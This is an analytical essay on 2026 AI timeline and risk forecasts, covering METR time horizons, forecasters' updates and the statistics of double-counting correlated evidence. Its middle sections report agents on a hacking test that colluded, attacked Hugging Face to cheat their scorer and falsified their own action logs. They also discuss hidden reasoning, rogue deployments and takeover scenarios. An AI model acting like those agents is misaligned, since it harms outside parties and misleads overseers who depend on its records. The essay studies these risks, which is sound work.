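The scenario shows how this could happen, but it doesn't estimate how likely it is. AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible one, then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. The project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes slowing down look harder. In it, two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, and the project also revisits the step in which OpenBrain simply shuts Agent-4 down.

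In the story, the same training that makes Agent-4 good at long, difficult tasks also gradually distorts its goals. If that happened in reality, a steep rise in horizons would be some evidence of worsening propensities too. This evidence would be indirect, because developers could train two equally capable models in ways that gave them different goals.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed public evidence about propensity so far. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each one to work alone. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve by the permitted route.

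METR found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find information about the program that would score their work so they could trick it into passing them. Their written reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They took part anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents.

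Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts of them. These were obvious tests, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. The tampering was aimed at the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

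These numbers are hard to turn into a general rate of misbehaviour. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI started, but an agent could join only if it found the others. Among 533 agents that were already communicating well before the attack, more than 90% joined quickly. According to the LessWrong version of the report, at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. The setting also encouraged misconduct, since the agents were doing a hacking test with some safeguards switched off and many had tasks they could not complete honestly. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

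In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the single-agent cheating of six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was worried by changes in the scale of the misconduct and in the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She thinks another jump of this size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company, and that within six months frontier agents will probably be capable of starting one.

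A commenter on her post suggested a simpler description, that the systems were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful. The evidence fits this well, since the agents were trying to pass a test and METR did not find them seeking power for its own sake. But this is only partly reassuring, because a system that attacks an outside company to pass a test has already ignored its overseers' limits, and a more ambitious task could give it reasons to resist being stopped.

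The incident also suggests how the abilities that lengthen time horizons might produce bad behaviour. OpenAI called its research model "highly persistent". Persistence helps an agent finish a long task, but it may also keep the agent looking for forbidden methods when the permitted one is blocked. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The idea that persistence and misconduct rise together is therefore still a conjecture.

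METR's horizons also describe one agent working alone. In February, Cotra suggested in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that once single agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make progress on projects of any size. At Hugging Face, agents working together reached milestones that METR thinks one agent probably could not have reached, although their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. In Anthropic's own experiments, described on its *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A forecast based on single agents could therefore underestimate both what a group can do and how badly it might behave.

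Evidence like this can matter more for risk than another doubling of the time horizon. The formula behind the safety assessments multiplies the chances that a model is able to cause harm, that it tries, and that it gets past the safeguards. If the chance that it is able is already 80%, further growth in ability can multiply the risk through that term by at most 1.25. An incident that raises the estimated chance of trying from 1% to 5% multiplies the risk by five. The time horizon is still relevant because greater ability could make safeguards easier to defeat, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that a model tries to cause harm.

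### Reasoning that nobody can read

METR could study the agents' motives because the agents wrote out their reasoning and did not seem to be trying to falsify it. A model that could plan an attack without writing anything down would leave investigators with much less evidence.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) measures how much models can do without a written chain of thought (CoT). It tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, requiring each model to answer without first reasoning in text. It fits time horizons using METR's method, based on human completion times that were partly measured and partly estimated by an AI model.

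GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes without written reasoning. The horizon without written reasoning has doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691 days), and would reach about 25 minutes by 2030 on the central trend. Redwood Research's earlier *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*, which tested only mathematics, reported a similar horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 but a shorter doubling time of nine months.

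Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether it is being tested. Three minutes is probably too short to plan a long-term bid for power or collusion with other copies. Twenty-five minutes would allow much more.

The horizon without written reasoning is more relevant to control than METR's is, and it has grown much more slowly. At METR's latest rate, the ordinary horizon grows about tenfold in a year, while the horizon without written reasoning roughly doubles. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which accounts for most of the gains since GPT-4. So far, then, METR's horizon has grown rapidly mostly because of reasoning that people can read, provided the written record is accurate. A faster METR trend does not by itself mean that models are getting better at planning in secret.

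But the three minutes are a lower bound, because models may do worse when forced to answer abruptly, and a model could learn to hide reasoning in text that looks innocent. Ward and colleagues measured only what models could do unseen, and they do not claim that current models are hiding their reasoning.

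## Have forecasters counted the same evidence more than once?

Within a few weeks in November 2026, several well-known people in AI safety shortened their timelines and gave graver warnings. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the most influential new evidence was METR's study of research at Anthropic. People who relied on it could have counted evidence twice by treating several related measures of progress as separate confirmations. They could also have done so by raising their estimate of loss-of-control risk because they expected automation sooner, then raising it again because the same trend looked alarming.

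### How many separate signals are there?

Forecasters usually cite several indicators together. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists seven pieces of evidence, including fast-growing AI revenue, METR's chart and a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. They argue that a consistent shift across independent methods strengthens the evidence, although all the methods have significant limitations.

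How much stronger the signal gets depends on whether the methods tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Suppose there are n equally accurate indicators, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. Together they are worth

effective number of signals = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

The formula for the effective number comes from the variance of an average. If each measurement has an error variance of σ², the average of n independent measurements has a variance of σ²/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance falls only to σ² · (1 + (n − 1) · r) / n. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance.

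Five signals whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent signals (5 / 4.2). Collecting more signals of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

Suppose each of the five signals would, on its own, double the odds that AI progress is fast, and a reader starts at 40%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the results are:

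| How the reader treats the signals | Odds multiplied by | Probability of fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| One signal only | 2 | 57% |
| Five signals, errors correlated at 0.8 | 2.3 | 60% |
| Five signals, treated as independent | 32 | 96% |

A reader who ignores the correlation ends up nearly certain on evidence that is barely better than a single measurement.

The r in the formula is the correlation between the errors, not between the readings. Two accurate thermometers give nearly the same reading all day because both follow the temperature, and their agreement is informative. If both hang in direct sunlight, they still agree, but both read too high. So two AI indices can rise together without either being redundant. To judge whether one is redundant, a reader has to know how each index could be wrong.

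### Why the benchmark measures go wrong together

The indicators forecasters cite most include METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and AECI, Anthropic's version of that index. Naam reports that, among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizon and the ECI also share a statistical method, item-response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from records of who answered what correctly. Unlike METR, Epoch doesn't convert its scores into an outside unit such as working time, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the scores harder to interpret.

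The more serious link is that all three measures rely mostly on checkable tasks, the kind developers train their models on. If this training improves models faster on these tasks than on others, all three measures will overstate general progress, and averaging them would not remove that error.

Some estimates that appear to confirm each other come from the same measurement. Benjamin Todd converted AECI scores into time horizons to estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Someone who cites both the rise in AECI and Todd's estimate as evidence is counting AECI twice.

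Forecasts can also share a source less visibly. After METR's study, Todd extended Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads, and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. He described this as "lining up with other methods" in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Lifland and colleagues also extended a chart of automation levels at Anthropic, apparently the same one, and got late 2027. Extending the same data should give similar dates, so the agreement is evidence only that neither forecast made a mistake in the extrapolation.

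Nobody has published an estimate of r for these indicators, and the 0.8 above is an illustration. Estimating r would require a measure of what AI can do that doesn't depend on the tests.

### Indicators with errors of their own

Uplift trials are closer to independent evidence. Researchers have people do some of their ordinary tasks with AI and others without it, and compare the times. A model that excels only at tidy, checkable problems would save people little time on the rest of their work, so the trial would reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in benchmarks. Trials have their own sources of error, such as AI enthusiasts' reluctance to join METR's experiment, but these are unrelated to how benchmarks score tasks.

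However, the 12-fold uplift figure that attracted attention in November came from informal Slack polls and interviews with Anthropic's staff, not from a trial, according to the Indian Express. Anthropic follows its own benchmark scores closely, so its employees' impressions may partly reflect those scores.

Prices and the supply of computing power can distort revenue, but an overly easy benchmark can't. In November 2026, revenue also diverged from other signs of AI progress. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, covers an interview in which Patel, a podcaster, and Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Revenue is more valuable as evidence because it can differ from the other indicators.

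Investment is less independent of METR's chart than revenue is. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with predictive value, because investors have their own money at stake. But Nguyen and Fithian think the chart has presumably convinced many people that AI investments will pay off. To the extent that it has, a forecaster who cites both the chart and the spending counts the chart twice. The spending still helps cause AI progress, because it buys the computing power used to produce better models.

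The companies' internal success rates come from tasks that researchers needed done, so faulty METR tasks or bad estimates of human completion times can't affect them. They depend on which tasks people choose to delegate and how well an AI classifier judges the results. OpenAI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes was about 1/33 of what the ECI predicted. Part of that gap comes from using different people's working times to measure task length, but its size suggests that the two measures don't share many errors.

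Suppose, using invented numbers, that the errors in the horizon, the ECI and AECI are correlated at 0.8, and that errors in revenue and internal success rates are correlated at 0.3 with each other and with everything else. Three of the ten pairs then have a correlation of 0.8 and seven have 0.3, for an average of 0.45, so a plain average of the five indicators is worth about 1.8 independent signals. Dropping two of the three benchmark measures raises this slightly, to about 1.9, because the plain average of all five gives the benchmarks three-fifths of the weight.

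Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect indicators together, such as time horizons, scores on privately held benchmarks, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Keeping a benchmark private prevents models from seeing the answers in advance, but if a program grades it, it favours the same kind of work as time horizons do. Researchers' accounts are the least precise of the three, but they add more to the evidence from time horizons than such benchmarks do.

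### What METR's study added to Anthropic's own figures

METR had a lot of information that the public didn't, including internal measures of training efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. In his interview with Patel, Christiano said METR concluded that all of this "paints the same picture as this very noisy benchmark data". For two signals, the formula above becomes 2 / (1 + r), so the benchmark scores and the internal data together are worth between one and two independent signals. Outsiders can't tell where in that range they fall, because Anthropic redacted most of the internal data.

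METR's judgment is separate from Anthropic's, but the two rest on shared data. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of METR's study turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies. METR takes no money from those companies and now requires staff to withdraw from a project in such cases. METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement from a group with its own data would be, though none of this is evidence that the estimate is wrong.

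A partial check came later in November. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's main one, although many of its employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If heavy use of AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should have seen a similar effect.

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though the analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed. OpenAI's result shares the weaknesses of all such benchmarks, but it comes from different models and a different company, so it deserves weight as new evidence. A forecaster who changed their forecast a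 lot because of METR's study should have reversed part of that change.

### What four people changed, and why

The people who reacted most publicly to METR's study gave different kinds of estimates about different events:

| | Timeline before | Timeline after | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher around 2030 | 2027 | Very worried that people may lose control within 3 to 12 months |
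| Paul Christiano | In 2023, 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | Chance of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Ajeya Cotra | In January 2026, 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year | No date, but some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year | No figure |
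| Zvi Mowshowitz | Already short | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% likely, after a minor change | A permanent loss of control in 2027 is realistic but unlikely |

Even the meaning of "control" varies. After Lifland's post, an OpenAI employee who writes as roon complained that some people use "no longer in control" to mean human extinction, and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Averaging the last column of the table would therefore mix different events.

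**Lifland and the AI Futures Project.** Lifland and colleagues forecast both the Superhuman AI Researcher and AI that can automate all white-collar work, which they say has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They call METR's report the biggest source of evidence for their change of view.

Their extrapolations aren't all independent. Extending recent growth in research taste and filtering the simulated futures both use METR's estimate of the pace, and the extrapolations of staff uplift and automation levels both use Anthropic's own figures. The resulting dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. That spread shows how much the answer depends on the method if the Anthropic data are correct, but not how wrong the answer would be if those data were misleading, so the true uncertainty is wider.

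Lifland and colleagues can legitimately use the trend to estimate when AI will become dangerous, because they have separate reasons for thinking it will. They think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would put people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. A slower trend at Anthropic would have given companies longer to solve these problems, but it would not have shown that they had solved any of them.

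In the first of three public lectures (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), Christiano (2026) defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, while anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way, but hoped the actual chance would be lower because they won't.

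His numbers allow a rough test for double counting. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year and a takeover has a one-in-two chance of following, the chance of both is

1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%

In the interview, Christiano said that the risk over the next year is significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed. Someone could reach roughly that figure by using the pace of progress once, to estimate the chance that superintelligence arrives within the year, and multiplying by a separate estimate of what would follow. A figure of 30% or 40% would have been hard to explain this way. The comparison is rough because it assumes that any takeover would need superintelligence and would happen in the same year. Christiano also says that he has no quantitative model or comparable past cases, and that any such number is a subjective opinion.

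His reasons for the one-in-two estimate are about propensity. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He also thinks the attack on Hugging Face went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. None of this evidence comes from METR's time horizons.

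His evidence about speed overlaps. He named two recent observations that had changed his mind: AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR's findings about Anthropic. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest kinds of research to check, so both observations come from the area where benchmarks are likely to overstate AI's abilities. He should give them more weight than a single observation, because an original proof is a real achievement and not a test score, but less weight than two independent ones.

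Cotra's forecasts before METR's study show that a forecaster can expect longer horizons without giving automation a higher probability. In January 2026 she expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. In February, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, she raised this to over 100 hours, about two extra doublings. In January she had also given a 10% probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but she later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that 10% felt right again.

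She defined full automation strictly: firing every human researcher and engineer would slow progress by only 25%. She thought that would need research judgment and creativity, which the horizon doesn't measure. The new horizon did remove an argument against early automation. In late 2025, a two-hour horizon had given her colleague Nikola a reason to think that full automation was not close, but by February she no longer saw any solid trend that could rule out early automation. Losing a reason to think early automation unlikely is a much weaker update than gaining a reason to think it likely, and she treated it that way.

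After the Anthropic study, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Rodriguez describes this threshold as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's central figures are slightly below that if only the speedup caused by AI counts, so whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on the threshold's wording and METR's wide margin of error.

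Mother Jones quotes Cotra warning that the AI systems that emerge from such a feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and overpower people. That claim is about capability and depends on the pace of progress. Her evidence about what agents are inclined to do is separate, and came from her investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But she works at METR, so her alarm about METR's findings doesn't corroborate them. She has also said that the debate most urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence.

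Mowshowitz read the same study but changed his views little. He thinks people who changed theirs a lot were updating late, and he asks whether they are really so sensitive to "the exact set of points on the AECI graph".

Forecasters would have counted the same evidence twice if they updated on Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 and then updated just as far again on METR's 1.9, because most of the data points were the same. Those who ignored Anthropic's earlier estimates and later accepted METR's used the evidence only once. The public statements don't show whether anyone counted it twice. Lifland and colleagues' August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures imply, which suggests that they had not counted it before.

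Mowshowitz's view of the risk also rests on something other than speed. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027. He thinks the main disagreement is whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but with far more capable agents, could grow until people could not reverse it. Agents that took over the scoring process might go on to take over the whole company to protect what they had gained. He also says this might not happen, because the agents might get their reward and want nothing further, they might decide the risk was too great, or people might notice in time. A faster trend means such an incident could happen sooner, but it doesn't determine whether people could reverse it.

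These four people's judgments are also not independent. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. Three of the four changed their minds or became more alarmed in response to the same METR study, and Mowshowitz's post about it quotes Cotra, Todd and Ryan Greenblatt. Someone who became alarmed because "so many experts" had would mostly be counting that study several times. The magazine also says that even in this community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be years away than months.

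### A Keeling Curve for AI risk

The clearest argument for using METR's chart directly as evidence of danger compares it to a climate record. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2026) likened the chart to the Keeling Curve, which tracks rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Keeling Curve helped orient global climate strategy, and Steinhardt thinks the time-horizon chart could do the same for AI risk.

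Nguyen and Fithian object that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity that instruments measure directly, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that other statisticians can criticize and improve. Their own reanalysis gives different horizons from the same data. Unlike the Keeling Curve, a time horizon also depends on which tasks researchers choose.

Another difference matters more for double counting. The Keeling Curve became alarming because physicists could separately calculate roughly how much warming a given increase in carbon dioxide causes. No comparable formula connects a longer time horizon to loss of control. That connection depends on how developers train their models, whether safeguards work and what people decide to do, and each of these needs its own evidence.

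The comparison is still fair as a claim about attention. A single, regularly updated chart can persuade governments to prepare, even if no one can convert it into a probability of disaster. But a reader who takes the chart as a measure of danger, and then treats the forecasts and safety assessments that use it as separate evidence, will count the same trend several times.

### What surveys can show

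If forecasters generally use one trend to set both their timelines and their risk estimates, those who expect AI early should also assign a high chance of disaster. Large surveys of AI researchers are one place to check for this pattern, but their headline results concern dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the most recent survey put the median date at which machines outperform people at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than a survey conducted one year before. The date for full automation of all labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

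The researchers gave these answers in 2023, before METR had published any time horizons, so the shift can't be a response to METR's chart. It is a separate reason to think that expectations were already moving, but it doesn't show whether the chart is right.

Forecasts also depend heavily on the question asked. The two medians in the same survey are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that wording can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition is the same. A change of a few years in a forecaster's date, or a difference between two forecasters, can therefore reflect the question as much as the evidence.

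Their main finding on risk is that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. This counts against the idea that the data alone determine both beliefs. Some of these people may be counting the trend twice, or all of them may be counting it once and disagreeing about what automated research would lead to.

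Medians can't separate these possibilities, because they don't show whether the respondents with the earliest dates also give the highest risk estimates. A strong correlation between the two answers couldn't separate them either, since people who share the view that faster progress is more dangerous should give correlated answers. A survey would have to ask each person for the chance of early automation, the chance of losing control if it happens, the chance if it doesn't, and the overall chance of losing control, then ask again after a major new measurement.

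For example, suppose someone puts the chance of losing control at 30% with early automation and 10% without it. If METR's study raises their probability of early automation from 20% to 60%, their overall risk should rise from 14% to 22%. If they report 28% instead, either they have used the study twice or it has changed one of their two conditional estimates, and the second set of answers would show which. Of the four people above, only Christiano has published enough numbers for even a rough version of this check, and his numbers pass. We can't tell from the public record whether the others counted the trend twice.
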